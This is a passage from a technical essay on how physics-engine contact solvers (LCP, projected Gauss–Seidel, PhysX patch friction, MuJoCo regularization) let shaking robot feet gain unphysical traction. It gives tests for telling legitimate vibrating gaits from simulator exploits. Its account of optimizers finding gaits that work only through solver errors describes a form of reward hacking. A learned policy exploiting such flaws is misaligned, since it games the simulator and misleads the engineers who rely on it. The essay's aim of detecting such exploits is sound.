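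With semi-implicit Euler, the body's vertical velocity changes as follows:

after the loaded step: v₁ = v₂ − gh + 2gh = v₂ + gh

after the unloaded step: v₂ = v₁ − gh

For the body to return to its starting height every two steps, the two velocities must be equal and opposite. They are therefore +gh/2 and −gh/2, or about 2.5 cm/s up and down. The body moves at each velocity for one step, so it rises and falls by

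gh/2 × h = gh²/2 ≈ 0.12 mm

This is roughly the thickness of a sheet of paper, and the cycle repeats 100 times a second.

The robot moves forward by sweeping its feet back a distance s relative to its body during the loaded step, while friction holds them still on the ground. During the unloaded step, it swings them forward again without resistance. A heavy body keeps almost the same speed throughout, so it travels at s/h, where h is the length of a time step. With 5 ms steps, a 1 mm sweep gives 0.2 m/s. A leg 30 cm long swings only 0.2 degrees to cover that distance, so the robot would appear to glide.

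A controller that acts every 20 milliseconds can use a slower version, with four loaded steps followed by four unloaded ones. The body then bobs by about 1 mm at 25 Hz, and a 4 mm sweep gives the same 0.2 m/s. The policy for the light robots Bolt and Solo acted often enough to use the 100 Hz version, but it is not known whether it did.

This gait doesn't break the laws of motion. A real body would move in nearly the same way if the floor pushed it with a force of 2mg for 5 milliseconds and then not at all for 5 milliseconds. It would bob by gh²/4, or 0.06 mm. This is half the simulated amount because the body's velocity would change gradually within each interval.

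### The traction budget

It might seem that doubling the load on a foot also doubles the grip available to the robot. It does so for one step, but the robot pays for it in the next. If the vertical velocity is the same at the start and end of a cycle of length T, the upward impulses from the floor must exactly cancel gravity:

sum of normal impulses = m g T

In each step, the friction cone limits the sideways impulse to μ times the normal impulse. Adding up the steps gives

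sum of friction impulses ≤ μ × sum of normal impulses = μ m g T

Dividing by T shows that the average traction cannot exceed μ times the robot's weight. In the two-step gait, friction can supply an impulse of 2μmgh in the loaded step and nothing in the next, for an average force of μmg. A robot that keeps its feet evenly loaded has the same limit, which does not depend on the length of the time step, the number of feet or the pattern of loading.

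The argument holds only if gravity and the floor are the only vertical forces, the solver keeps every contact inside its friction cone at every step, and the simulator applies the solver's computed impulses to the body unchanged. Solvers that stop early or alter the contact law can violate the budget or change its size.

With μ = 0.5, no repeating gait can accelerate on level ground at more than 4.9 m/s² on average, or climb a slope steeper than about 27 degrees. As a slope gets steeper, the normal impulse shrinks, which reduces the maximum friction, while gravity's pull along the surface grows. The maximum friction equals that pull when the tangent of the angle equals μ. These limits are easy to test in a simulator by making the robot climb a steeper slope or tow a load.

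The budget limits thrust but does little to limit speed, because a robot moving at constant speed over level ground, without air resistance, needs no average traction. The two-step gait gives the robot a return stroke that takes little effort, since it does not have to lift a foot several centimetres or shift its weight onto another leg.

In one respect, shaking makes grip worse. According to *Reduction of friction by normal oscillations. II. In-plane system dynamics* (2016), when the load on a contact oscillates, its static friction depends on the smallest load in the cycle:

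effective static coefficient = μ₀ × (1 − ΔF / F)

F is the average load and ΔF is the size of the oscillation around it. In the two-step gait, ΔF equals F, so the effective coefficient is zero and any steady sideways pull moves the robot if its legs do not push back. For example, a sideways pull equal to a quarter of the robot's weight adds a speed of gh/4 during each unloaded step, and friction stops the robot during each loaded step. The robot creeps at an average of gh/8, or 6 mm/s, even with μ = 0.5. A vibrating robot that slides slowly down a gentle slope may therefore be behaving correctly.

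A gait can also stay within the traction budget and still be unphysical, because the budget limits momentum but not energy. The floor under Cheney's vibrating soft robots pushed sinking voxels back out with extra energy, but its average upward force over any repeating bounce would still have equaled the robot's weight.

### What a real foot would have to do

The simulated two-step gait depends on switching instantly between full grip and none. Turk, in *Sticky Feet*, built this ability directly into a world of evolving creatures made of point masses joined by springs that lengthen and shorten rhythmically. While a spring lengthens, the front point slides freely and the rear point sticks; while it shortens, the front point sticks and the rear point slides. The creatures crawl like inchworms in a flat world without gravity, where points can grip without being pressed down. In a contact solver,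 grip depends on load, but with rigid contact the load can also jump from zero to its full value between one step and the next.

A real foot compresses as it takes up load. If the weight of a 2 kg robot squeezes a rubber foot by 0.5 mm, the leg has to compress and release the rubber by 1 mm in every cycle to vary the load between zero and twice the weight. That is about eight times as far as the simulated body bobs. The load also takes time to build. A 50 g foot would vibrate on its own rubber at about 140 Hz, so when the leg suddenly pushes down, the contact needs roughly 1.8 milliseconds to reach full load, which is more than a third of a 5-millisecond step.

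Bristle robots have the same delay. In *A Study of a Class of Vibration-Driven Robots* (Notomista, Mayya and colleagues, 2019), a bent bristle has about a quarter of a motor turn to straighten and slip forward. The robot's step is longest when the motor turns at the bristle's natural frequency, and stiffer, shorter and lighter bristles recover faster. The best rate for a real vibrating robot thus depends on its materials and shape, while the best rate for the simulated two-step gait depends on how often the controller and the solver can change the load.

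A real contact also shifts a small distance before it slides fully, and *Reduction of friction by normal oscillations. I. Influence of contact stiffness* (2016) describes the physical origin of that distance as an unresolved question. In a rigid Coulomb contact, the distance is zero. This shift could matter for a gait with sweeps of a millimetre or less, but would matter much less for a robot that takes ordinary steps.

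A simulated foot on a perfectly flat floor is free to slide as soon as its load reaches zero, even if it has not risen at all. On a real floor, it would catch on bumps and grit. To rise 0.5 mm from rest and land again within 5 milliseconds, a foot would have to accelerate at more than 30 times gravity. Kim and colleagues' calculations showed their tiny bristle robots jumping by about a micrometre, but they disregarded the jump because the roughness of the floor and the bristles mattered more.

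Real surfaces can also switch between grip and glide without visible lifting, but by a different mechanism. In *Grip as Needed, Glide on Demand*, Atalla, Cumming and colleagues (2026) fitted two crawling machines with metal parts that vibrate by a few micrometres more than 20,000 times a second. The vibration compresses the air or liquid trapped between the surfaces, which pushes them apart and lowers the friction coefficient. A separate actuator provides the forward and backward strokes. Both machines travelled more than 90 percent of the distance they would have covered without slipping. A rigid-body simulator with a fixed friction coefficient does not model this effect, and a policy that shakes a leg at 100 Hz is far too slow to use it.

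### Telling a vibrating gait from an exploit

A gait exploits the simulator if it works only because of an error or simplification in the contact model. Vibrating at a high frequency or gliding smoothly doesn't prove this, since real machines do both. The recorded forces and foot movements are more useful evidence, as are the results of changing the simulation while keeping the controller the same.

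| Test | Expected of a legitimate gait | Sign of an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the contact impulses over many cycles. | The normal force averages to the robot's weight, and friction stays within the cone at every step. | The robot gets more traction than μ times its weight, or the impulses do not match its motion. |
| Compare the work done by the motors with the energy gained by the body and lost to friction and damping. | The motors supply all the energy. | The body gains energy that the motors did not supply. |
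| Record how the loaded feet slide on level ground. | At some point in each cycle, a loaded foot sticks or slides backward. | Loaded feet only slide forward, yet the robot keeps its speed. |
| Shorten the time step but keep the controller's timing in milliseconds. | The average speed settles toward a fixed value. | The speed keeps changing, or the motion collapses. |
| Give the feet realistic softness and the floor small bumps. | The robot may slow down but still travels. | The robot shakes on the spot. |

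The time-step test should use the same controller without retraining, since training at a shorter step could produce a new, faster gait. Small differences in contact can also send two simulated robots along different paths, so average speed and energy are better measures than exact positions.

A slowdown on a new surface is weak evidence that a gait exploits the simulator, because real vibrating robots are also sensitive to the surface. The micro-robot in *FAVbot* (2025) steers by changing its vibration frequency and reaches 6.9 cm/s, but it moves less well on Teflon and silicon than on glass. The softness and bumps in the last test should therefore match those of the foot and floor the robot is meant to use.

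The two-step gait passes the first four tests. Halving the time step while the controller still changes its command every 5 milliseconds leaves the robot's speed unchanged and shrinks its bob from 0.12 to 0.06 mm, the value for continuous motion. Only realistic feet and floors would expose the gait's weakness. A solver that works as intended can therefore produce a gait like this, and solving the same rigid contact equations more accurately would not remove it.

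## What can a shaking foot gain from LCP and iterative solvers?

The two-step gait works even when the solver applies the per-step contact law exactly. Many widely used engines only approximate that law. They replace the round friction cone with a pyramid, stop after a fixed number of passes, or compute the friction limit from the wrong load, and each shortcut can give a shaking foot a further advantage. Nobody has traced a published gait to one of these shortcuts, so the gaits below are calculated from the solvers' equations and documentation, though the light robots Bolt and Solo did learn their short, rapid steps in Bullet, which uses some of these shortcuts.

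### How an LCP solver finds the friction force

The round cone makes the contact conditions nonlinear. As Beker and colleagues recount, Stewart and Trinkle in 1996 and Anitescu and Potra in 1997 got around this by building the friction force from a few fixed directions d₁ to d_K, spaced evenly around the contact point:

f_t = λ₁d₁ + λ₂d₂ + … + λ_K d_K

The unknowns are the normal force f_n, the weights λ and one extra number, β. The no-penetration condition stays as it was, and two linear conditions replace Coulomb's law:

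0 ≤ β + d_k · v_t⁺ ⊥ λ_k ≥ 0, for every direction k

0 ≤ μ f_n − (λ₁ + … + λ_K) ⊥ β ≥ 0

Suppose there are four directions (forward, backward, left and right) and a loaded foot slides forward at 3 cm/s. For the backward direction, d · v is −3 cm/s, so β must be at least 3 cm/s. If β were larger, every weight λ would have to be zero. But a positive β requires the weights to add up to μ f_n, so β must be exactly 3 cm/s. The backward weight then equals the full limit, μ f_n, and the other weights are zero. If the foot sticks instead, β is zero and the weights can take any values that add up to μ f_n or less.

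A pivoting solver tentatively sets one side of each ⊥ to zero, solves the resulting linear equations, and swaps the sides of a pair when a forbidden negative value appears. Anitescu and Potra proved that one such method, Lemke's algorithm, finds a solution for any number of contacts. Stewart and Trinkle could guarantee a solution only for a single contact, or for several under conditions on the contact normals. ODE and Bullet both include pivoting solvers.

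### Friction that depends on direction

With four directions, the allowed friction forces form a diamond that fits inside the true circle. Friction reaches μ f_n along the four directions but only μ f_n/√2 halfway between them. Eight directions cut this variation to about 8 percent but add four more unknowns per contact.

Other engines limit the friction force separately along two perpendicular axes, which gives a square that encloses the circle and makes friction too strong along the diagonals. Beker and colleagues report such limits in Bullet's standard solver and in ODE's QuickStep. *DryScaleBoxFriction*, a reference page for OpenPLX, a language for describing simulation models, documents the same artifact, with a force √2 times larger along the diagonal than along either axis.

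The extra strength lets average traction exceed the traction budget of μ times the robot's weight. With μ = 0.5, a robot climbing along the diagonal of the square could manage a slope of 35 degrees instead of 27, if the engine keeps the axes fixed. A slow walker would gain just as much as a robot that shakes.

The friction pyramid also makes friction point in the wrong direction. When Le Lidec and colleagues gave a cube a push along a straight line, it veered sideways. *CLASH* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) still lists this misalignment among the known drawbacks of LCP simulators.

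A foot that shakes straight forward and back under constant load gains nothing from the friction pyramid's error, because the error reverses with the slip. A foot can gain by sliding diagonally on the return stroke. The table gives the calculated backward drag, as a fraction of μ f_n, on a foot that slides forward at an angle, with the pyramid's axes pointing forward and sideways.

| Angle between slip and forward | Round cone | Diamond (four directions) | Square (two axes) |
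|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

With a diamond-shaped friction limit, sliding friction acts only along whichever of the diamond's four corner directions best opposes the slip. When the foot moves sideways faster than forward, all the friction is sideways and none resists the forward motion.

Suppose a foot under constant load pushes straight back for half of each cycle and returns at 60 degrees from straight ahead for the other half, alternating between left and right. While the body is still at rest, real Coulomb friction would give an average thrust of a quarter of μ f_n. The diamond-shaped friction limit doubles that thrust, and the square one reduces it to zero. One engine can therefore make the gait look better than it is, while another makes it look useless.

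PhysX, the engine behind Isaac, can treat the axes separately in another way. According to NVIDIA's documentation for version 5.4.1, its projected Gauss–Seidel solver can produce asymmetries in certain edge cases when friction changes between static and dynamic. The alternative solver, temporal Gauss–Seidel (TGS), avoids this by combining the impulses along both axes, which takes slightly more computation. A walking foot switches between static and dynamic friction a few times a second, but a shaking foot may switch at every stroke, so it could trigger these rare edge cases routinely.

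### Contact that begins before the foot lands

The gap term in the no-penetration condition lets friction act on a foot before it lands, and a chattering gait could use this error in every cycle. Suppose each step lasts 5 milliseconds, and the feet in the two-step gait rise 1 millimetre during the unloaded step and return to the floor during the loaded one. The solver gives each foot nearly the full normal impulse and keeps it from moving sideways for the whole loaded step, even though the foot only reaches the floor at the end.

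A real foot has to land before it can grip. If the leg pushes a 50 g foot down with 40 N, about twice the weight of a 2 kg robot, the foot takes 1.6 milliseconds to fall 1 millimetre from rest. If the leg also pushes backward with 20 N, the foot moves back half a millimetre, which is half of the 1-millimetre stroke, before it lands.

The gain is largest when the robot needs thrust to accelerate or climb. The extra clearance also makes the gait harder to detect, because half-millimetre bumps in the floor no longer trip the feet. A shorter time step would expose the gait, because the simulated foot would then spend several steps in the air before it gripped.

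Anitescu and Potra's version applies the no-penetration rule to the normal velocity instead of the gap. If the engine switches a contact on only once the surfaces meet, a foot 1 millimetre above the floor gets no contact impulse and may end the step below it. The engine then has to push the foot out, which can add energy, as it did for the soft robots that drew energy from the floor.

### Projected Gauss–Seidel, pass by pass

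Game engines rarely use pivoting. Their usual method is projected Gauss–Seidel (PGS), which corrects one contact at a time. For each contact, with all impulses as they currently stand, it does the following:

1. It computes the velocity that the contact point would have at the end of the step.
2. It changes the normal impulse by just enough to cancel any motion into the floor, and sets the result to zero if it comes out negative.
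3. It changes the friction impulse to cancel the sideways motion, then cuts it back to μ times the normal impulse if it exceeds that limit.

It then moves to the next contact. One pass covers every contact, and the solver repeats the passes until the error is small or it reaches a set number. In the notation of Le Lidec and colleagues, slightly simplified, the normal update is

new impulse = max(0, old impulse − v_n / G_nn)

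where G_nn measures how easily a vertical push moves that contact point. Each pass is cheap, and Beker and colleagues list PGS solvers in Bullet, ODE, PhysX, Chrono, MuJoCo and Simple, though the details differ and MuJoCo uses another method by default.

The solver needs repeated passes because correcting one contact disturbs the others. Suppose a uniform 1 kg beam stands on a foot at each end and the time step is 10 milliseconds. Each foot should supply an impulse of 0.049 N·s per step. An upward push at one end drives the other end down half as fast, so the first pass supplies too little impulse. Starting from zero, it gives the left foot 0.025 N·s and the right foot 0.037 N·s, which is 62.5 percent of the total needed to support the beam. A second pass raises this to 91 percent and a third to 98 percent.

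This hardly affects a standing robot, because engines usually start from the previous step's impulses (warm starting), which are already close to the answer when the load changes slowly. A chattering foot changes its load every step or every few steps, so the stored impulse is wrong each time. If the beam's feet lost and regained their load every second step, and the solver made one pass from zero each time, the right foot would always start with 50% more load than the left. Equal strokes by both feet could then turn the beam, only because the left foot comes first in the solver's list.

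Stopping the solver early does not by itself break the traction budget. In the scheme above, every friction impulse stays within the limit set by its own normal impulse, even after a single pass, so the budget holds if the engine applies exactly these impulses to the body. Stopping early can instead make feet sink, slip when they should stick, or carry the wrong share of the load.

Light feet under a heavy body can make convergence much slower. Le Lidec and colleagues stacked a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 g cube, and the contact-by-contact methods had not converged by the limit of 10,000 passes. Robots have less extreme mass ratios, but ODE treats joints as additional constraints between separate bodies, as Bullet did originally, so a light foot between a heavy trunk and the floor poses a milder form of the same problem.

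By default, the PGS solver in PhysX gives friction fewer passes than the normal forces. It applies friction only in the last three position iterations and in all velocity iterations, according to NVIDIA, while the TGS solver applies it throughout. A setting extends friction to every PGS iteration.

The engine can partly correct the resulting drift with "strong friction", which stores the small error left at the end of each step and accounts for it in the next. NVIDIA's *PxMaterialFlag* recommends the feature for objects that are coming to rest, which might otherwise creep down a slope. A foot that loses contact every other step might not receive this correction. If the engine discards the stored error at each lift-off, the foot could slip a little in the same direction in every step when it bears weight, without being corrected.

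### A friction limit taken from the wrong load

In step 3 above, the friction limit comes from the normal impulse that the foot receives in the same time step. The traction budget depends on this, but some models take the limit from another source.

The simplest way to set the friction limit is to assume a constant normal force. In OpenPLX's *DryConstantNormalForceFriction*, the user supplies this force, and the limit is always the force times the friction coefficient. A foot that barely touches the floor therefore has the same friction limit as one that carries the whole robot. The documentation calls the model "VERY approximative".

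Suppose the user sets the friction limit for each foot of a two-legged robot to μ m g, which is correct when the robot stands on one leg. With both feet down, the robot has twice the traction it should have. If each foot touches the floor for three quarters of every cycle, the total limit averages 1.5 μ m g. Each additional contact, such as a knee or the belly, adds another μ m g.

If the friction limit is constant, shifting weight off a foot doesn't help it slide back, because the foot meets full friction as long as it touches the floor. To return freely, it has to leave the floor, though a very small gap is enough. The best gait would therefore combine light touches with tiny hops, and would not bob as the two-step gait does. If the limit is large enough, a foot could even hold the robot on a vertical wall just by touching it.

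#### Friction counted twice

PhysX can exceed the limit in a different way. Its default "patch" model applies friction at a few anchor points instead of at every contact, and a patch can have two anchors. NVIDIA's *PxFrictionType* recommends this model because it is stable with few solver iterations and takes little computation, needing at most four friction constraints for each pair of touching objects.

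A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Unusual friction coefficient behaviour in PhysX 3.4* explains that an object on a ramp had too much friction because the patch model bases friction on the sum of all normal forces in the patch. The reply suggests halving the coefficient to get roughly the expected behaviour. This is consistent with a simple model in which each of the two anchors can apply friction up to μ f_n, where f_n is the total normal force, for a combined limit of 2μ f_n.

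If that is right, a foot could change its friction limit without changing its load. A flat sole would have two anchors and a limit of 2μ f_n, while the same foot rocked onto one corner would have one anchor and a limit of μ f_n. If the robot pushed back on the flat sole and returned on the corner for equal times under constant load, its average thrust would be half of μ f_n. Under Coulomb's law the average thrust would be zero, because friction does not depend on the area of contact. A round foot that touches at one point has only one anchor and could not do this.

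Unity's *Physics improvedPatchFriction*, a manual page for a game engine built on PhysX, describes an optional mode in current versions that keeps static and dynamic friction from exceeding the analytical result. The uneven placement of the anchors is a separate problem. Unity explains in its issue tracker that the patch model picks two of a box's four contacts, so the result is never symmetrical. Unity suggests using the two-directional model, which applies friction at every contact point, and more solver iterations.

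#### A limit that arrives one step late

A solver can also limit friction using an outdated normal load. If it starts from the previous step's impulses, updates friction before the normal force, and stops after one pass, its friction limit is μ times the previous step's normal impulse.

Over a repeating cycle, the delayed limits add up to the same total as the correct ones, so the traction budget survives as long as the foot keeps touching the floor. In the two-step gait, however, the timing is exactly reversed:

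| Step | Normal impulse | Correct friction limit | Limit with a one-step lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded: foot sweeps back | 2mgh | 2μmgh | 0 |
| Unloaded: foot swings forward | 0 | 0 | 2μmgh |

The foot slides freely during the push and grips during the return, so the robot moves backward, at the same 0.2 m/s for a 1-millimetre sweep. An optimizer would soon find the opposite timing, in which the foot pushes while it carries no load. That controller would run forward in the faulty simulator and backward in a correct one, so changing the solver is an unusually clear test. The error would also show in the recorded forces, because the friction on an unloaded foot lies outside the friction cone.

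The lag matters less as the rhythm slows. Suppose a foot carries twice the robot's weight for n steps and nothing for the next n, and slides at its friction limit throughout. The average thrust is then

average thrust = (1 − 2/n) × μ m g

For n = 1, this gives a thrust of −μ m g, so the gait reverses. The thrust is zero for n = 2 and half the correct value for n = 4. A trot at two cycles per second with 5-millisecond steps has n = 50 and loses only 4 percent, so the error is easy to miss in normal walking.

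This lag does not occur when the solver updates normal forces first, as in the numbered list above. Further passes also reduce it, because friction then uses a normal impulse from the current step.

### Several correct answers

Sometimes the contact conditions have more than one solution, and which one the robot gets depends on the solver's history. The standard example is a box resting on four corners, where many different sets of corner forces produce the same motion. Beker and colleagues point out that a warm-started solver's answer depends on its starting values, and that a Gauss–Seidel method's answer also depends on the order in which it visits the contacts.

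Le Lidec and colleagues saw the effect when they dragged a cube across a plane. While the cube stuck, the contact-by-contact solvers produced friction forces at its corners that stretched it without moving it. Such forces cancel, so they cannot propel a robot by themselves, but they matter more when they change which foot carries the weight.

Suppose a four-legged machine stands with its feet at the corners of a rectangle and its weight in the centre, and the solver treats its joints as rigid. Any split of the weight between the two diagonal pairs of feet keeps it balanced. In reality, the legs and the floor compress slightly, so all four feet carry about the same load. A warm-started PGS solver instead keeps whatever split it has from the previous step.

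The machine raises one diagonal pair of feet for a single step, and the other pair takes the whole weight. When the raised feet touch down gently, no foot is sinking into the floor, so the solver has no error to correct and leaves their load at zero. The machine can then slide these feet forward without friction. Next it raises the loaded pair for a single step, which moves the weight back to the first pair, and slides the newly unloaded pair forward.

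This only works if the joints don't determine how weight is divided among the feet. A four-legged robot with point feet and three torque-controlled joints per leg has 18 degrees of freedom and only 12 components of contact force, so its joint torques normally determine the load on each foot. Creatures with stiff, position-controlled limbs are better candidates, and so are simple machines with many feet. If the robot has flat feet, the forces at the corners of each sole may be undetermined, but a gait gains little from moving load between them.

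Friction can also make the motion ambiguous, which Beker and colleagues describe as the per-step counterpart of Painlevé's paradox. In principle, a controller could then use the forces of one step to steer the solver toward a favourable result in the next. No published gait does this, and configurations with ambiguous motion may be too rare for an optimizer to find.

### Solvers that aim at the exact law

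Some newer engines keep the round cone. RaiSim, a simulator for robotics, goes through the contacts one by one as PGS does, but tries to solve each contact fully before moving on. It first checks whether the foot would lift off without a force, then whether a force inside the cone could hold it still. If neither is true, the foot must slide, and the solver looks for a force on the surface of the cone that gives the foot no vertical velocity.

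RaiSim's code is closed, so Le Lidec and colleagues rebuilt the method from its published description. They found that it respects the no-penetration rule and the friction limit, but that friction does not always point directly against the sliding. For a sliding foot, their formula can be written as

v_t is proportional to −(f_t + μ² f_n r)

Here r describes how far an upward push on the foot moves it horizontally. It is zero for a block pushed through its centre, and the direction is then correct, but it is usually nonzero for a foot on a leaning leg.

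The formula implies a gait that Coulomb's law rules out. Suppose an upward push on the foot moves it backward half as fast as it moves it up, so r points backward with size 0.5, and μ is 0.5. The leg now shakes the foot left and right. For the foot to slide purely sideways, the bracket must have no forward or backward part, so friction must include a forward push of

μ² × 0.5 × f_n = 0.125 f_n

The push does not change direction when the foot reverses, because the second term in the bracket does not depend on the slip. Shaking the foot from side to side therefore pushes the robot forward with a force equal to an eighth of the load on the foot. Under Coulomb's law, friction would act only from side to side.

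The energy still comes from the motors. Multiplying the formula by the friction force shows that friction removes energy whenever the foot would otherwise move into the floor. Friction also stays within the traction budget, so checking energy or the traction budget would not detect the gait, but comparing the directions of slip and friction would. Feet that slide only along the direction in which the leg leans gain nothing, because friction there can point only two ways and the method selects the correct one.

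It is unclear how much this matters in practice. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used a simulator with this contact solver to train a good walking policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal. The training produced a trot, although none was specified, and the policy's average speed on the real robot was off by 2.2 percent, an error 1.1 percent higher than in simulation. But the simulation also included a neural network, trained on measurements from the real motors, that reproduced their delays and limits. That alone may have discouraged rapid shaking, so the result does not show what the contact solver would allow with ideal motors.

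Simple and Kamino aim at the full law, including the direction of friction. Both rely on a mathematical device called the de Saxcé correction, which adds μ times the foot's sliding speed to its vertical velocity. With this addition, a single condition on the friction cone expresses both the no-penetration rule and Coulomb's law. The sliding speed is unknown at first, so the solver works in a loop:

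1. It assumes a sliding speed, which turns the rest of the problem into a convex one.
2. It improves the forces at all contacts together.
3. It computes the new sliding speed and repeats.

If the loop converges, the result satisfies the exact per-step law, but Beker and colleagues caution that convergence isn't guaranteed in general. Kamino runs the same method on graphics processors for many simulations at once. A limit on the number of iterations may leave the assumed sliding speed out of date, especially for a foot that stops and starts at every step.

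A converged solution removes the pyramid's preferred directions, the misplaced friction limits and the sideways-shaking gait. Contact still occurs early if the engine keeps the gap term, and when several motions satisfy the law, convergence does not determine which one the simulator produces.

The two-step gait also remains, and an experiment by Le Lidec and colleagues suggests why a better solver would hardly affect it. They simulated the four-legged robot Solo-12 with the same controller and several contact solvers. On a flat floor with μ = 0.9, where the feet mostly stuck, the robot's speed was almost the same with every solver. On bumpy ground with μ = 0.3, where the feet slid, the speeds soon diverged, and PGS sometimes failed to converge. In the two-step gait, a foot sticks while it carries load and slides only when it carries none, so different solvers would give similar results.

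## What can a shaking foot gain from convex and regularized solvers?

MuJoCo, Drake and Chrono make each step a convex problem by leaving out the de Saxcé correction, which adds μ times a foot's sliding speed to its vertical velocity. Without this correction, a sliding foot lifts off the floor. These engines also soften contact, which makes a gripping foot creep. Beker and colleagues still call such solvers the default choice for reinforcement learning, where many simulations must run at high speed, so policies often train with both artifacts.

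### The term that convex solvers drop

Write p for the contact impulse and n for the upward direction. A convex solver looks for the impulse inside the friction cone that minimizes

½ p·Gp + p·(v_free + n × gap/h)

When the foot touches the floor, the gap is zero and this expression equals the robot's kinetic energy at the end of the step, apart from a constant. The solver therefore picks the allowed impulse that leaves the least kinetic energy. This works well for stopping a falling foot or braking a sliding one. But a larger normal impulse permits more friction, so the solver can pick an impulse that throws the foot slightly upward if the extra friction removes more energy from the slide than the upward motion adds.

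The first example applied a 6 N sideways push to a 1 kg block, with μ = 0.5 and h = 10 milliseconds. Under the exact law, the block ended the step sliding at 11 mm/s, with no vertical motion. The convex solver raises the normal impulse from 0.098 to 0.102 N·s, and the extra friction slows the slide to 8.8 mm/s, but the block now rises at 4.4 mm/s. With the 4 N push, the block sticks and the two laws agree. They also agree when there is no friction, as MuJoCo's documentation notes.

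Regularization, a separate change, adds a small positive number R to each diagonal entry of G. When several sets of contact forces would produce the same motion, the solver then returns the set with the smallest weighted size, which spreads the load over all the feet. If the solver converges, the four-legged machine with stiff joints could no longer keep one pair of feet unloaded.

Chrono solves for the contact forces, while MuJoCo and Drake solve an equivalent problem for accelerations or velocities. Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model* describes a solver that also works with accelerations and takes its contact settings in MuJoCo's format, so most of what follows about MuJoCo should also apply to Genesis.

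### Why a sliding foot hovers

For a foot that slides under load, the convex problem without regularization gives

v_n⁺ + gap/h = μ × slip speed

The exact law has zero on the right. Multiplying by h turns the left side into the gap at the end of the step:

gap at end of step = h × μ × slip speed

With h = 5 milliseconds, μ = 1 and a slip speed of 1 m/s, the foot hovers 5 millimetres above the floor. In steady sliding it stays at that height, yet the floor still supports the robot's weight and friction still acts at its limit. At μ = 0.5 and a slip speed of 0.2 m/s, the height is half a millimetre.

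When a foot on the surface starts to slide, it rises at μ times its slip speed, as if it were climbing a frictionless ramp of slope μ that goes upward in whichever direction the foot moves. The foot therefore comes down only when its slip slows, not when the slip changes direction. If a foot shakes left and right 50 times a second, its speed peaks twice per cycle, so its hovering height rises and falls 100 times a second for as long as it stays loaded.

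The motors supply the energy for this lift. The convex conditions imply that contact cannot add energy to a body that has not sunk into the floor, so the upward motion takes its energy from the slide. Every impulse also stays inside the friction cone. Checks of energy and traction would therefore miss the artifact, but a record of foot height would reveal it, because a loaded foot would hang above the floor at a height that increases with its slip speed.

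### From a sideways shake to a hop

Lift-off lets a robot take weight off its feet without pushing down on them. In a calculated example, a 2 kg robot has two light legs that swing at the hip but cannot lengthen. The friction coefficient is 0.5, and the controller acts on every 5-millisecond time step.

In one simulation step, the feet slide apart at 0.2 m/s, moving 1 millimetre each. The contact rule gives them an upward velocity of 0.1 m/s, and because the legs are stiff, the body rises with them. The floor supplies about three times the impulse needed to support the robot for that step. The robot then spends about four steps in the air, at most 0.8 millimetres up, where the feet can return without friction. If the feet also slide backward while on the floor, part of the friction pushes the robot forward.

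Under the exact law, sliding the feet apart would not change the load on them. They would drag on the floor as hard during the return as during the push, and for longer.

The hop requires a slip faster than gh/μ, about 0.1 m/s here. Below that speed, gravity holds the robot at its hovering height. The feet must also skid during the push, which wastes work, whereas in the two-step gait they stick. A robot with knees can unload its feet with less energy by pushing down and pulling up. Lift-off would be most useful to simple creatures whose limbs swing but do not extend.

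### How MuJoCo's spring and damper change the lift-off

MuJoCo replaces the term gap/h by a reference acceleration, the acceleration the contact would have if it behaved like a spring and damper:

vertical reference = −b v_n − k × gap

sideways reference = −b v_t

Here b sets the damping and k the stiffness. The sideways line has no spring in MuJoCo's version with a round friction cone, because friction does not pull a foot back to an earlier position. For a foot that slides at a steady speed, and with the small term R ignored, the contact rule then becomes

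vertical acceleration = b × (μ × slip speed − v_n) − k × gap

The foot still tends to rise at μ times its slip speed, but it approaches that velocity over a time of about 1/b instead of jumping to it in one step. MuJoCo users choose b and k indirectly, through a time constant τ and a damping ratio. With critical damping, which returns the contact to rest without bouncing, b is about 2/τ and k about 1/τ². In steady sliding, the equation gives

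gap = (b/k) × μ × slip speed ≈ 2τ × μ × slip speed

For τ = 20 milliseconds, μ = 1 and 1 m/s, this would be 40 millimetres, eight times the earlier figure.

Feet don't hover that high in MuJoCo because a contact exerts force only when the distance between the surfaces is below a user-set margin. With a margin of zero, the foot has to overlap the floor to be pushed up. A sliding foot therefore rises out of the shallow dent it rests in, loses contact, falls back and rises again. For a block with τ = 20 milliseconds and moderate softness, the dent is about 0.4 millimetres deep, and at μ = 0.5 the block would begin these hops at a steady sliding speed of about 3 cm/s. The hops stay small because the floor can push only across the depth of the dent.

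The ratio b/k does not depend on the time step h. In the textbook version, halving h halves the lift, so a gait that relied on the lift would lose speed. In MuJoCo, halving h could leave the gait unchanged, so shortening the contact's time constant would be a more informative test.

MuJoCo's documentation mentions another omission that grows with speed. At contacts, the engine leaves out an acceleration that arises because the contact's geometry changes as the leg turns. For a foot moving at speed u relative to the hip on a leg of length L, this acceleration is roughly u²/L. The error depends on the square of the speed, so it has the same sign in forward and backward strokes and does not cancel. On a 30 cm leg, it is about 1 percent of gravity at 0.2 m/s and exceeds gravity at 2 m/s. It is unknown whether a gait could benefit from this error.

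### Why a gripping foot creeps

Regularization removes true static friction. For a foot that grips, with friction inside the cone, MuJoCo's equations reduce to

sideways acceleration = −b v_t − R f_t

If a foot neither moves nor accelerates, the left side and the first term are zero, so its friction force f_t must also be zero. The contact can therefore resist a sideways load only by moving. Beker and colleagues illustrate this with a pen held upright between two fingers. In a regularized simulator, the pen slides down under gravity however hard the fingers squeeze.

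The creep speed under a steady sideways load F follows from setting the acceleration to zero:

creep speed = R F / b

MuJoCo computes R from a setting called the impedance, d, which lies between 0 and 1. An impedance close to 1 makes a contact nearly rigid, and one close to 0 makes it almost absent. For a single block of mass m,

R = (1 − d)/d × 1/m

Suppose the 1 kg block has d = 0.9 and τ = 20 milliseconds, which makes b 100 per second. The 4 N push that left it motionless under the exact law now makes it creep at 4.4 mm/s, or 27 centimetres a minute. In the basic per-step form of regularization, without MuJoCo's damper, the creep speed is R h F, which shrinks with the time step.

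Unlike slipping at the friction limit, creep begins at any load, however small, and its speed is proportional to the load. A robot standing on a slope would therefore slide slowly downhill even on a surface with ample grip.

### When creep becomes a ratchet

What shaking does to a creeping foot follows from the same equation. Suppose the leg pushes the foot forward and backward in a repeating cycle, and friction stays inside the cone throughout. Over a whole cycle the foot's sideways acceleration averages to zero, so

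mean speed = −average(R × f_t) / b

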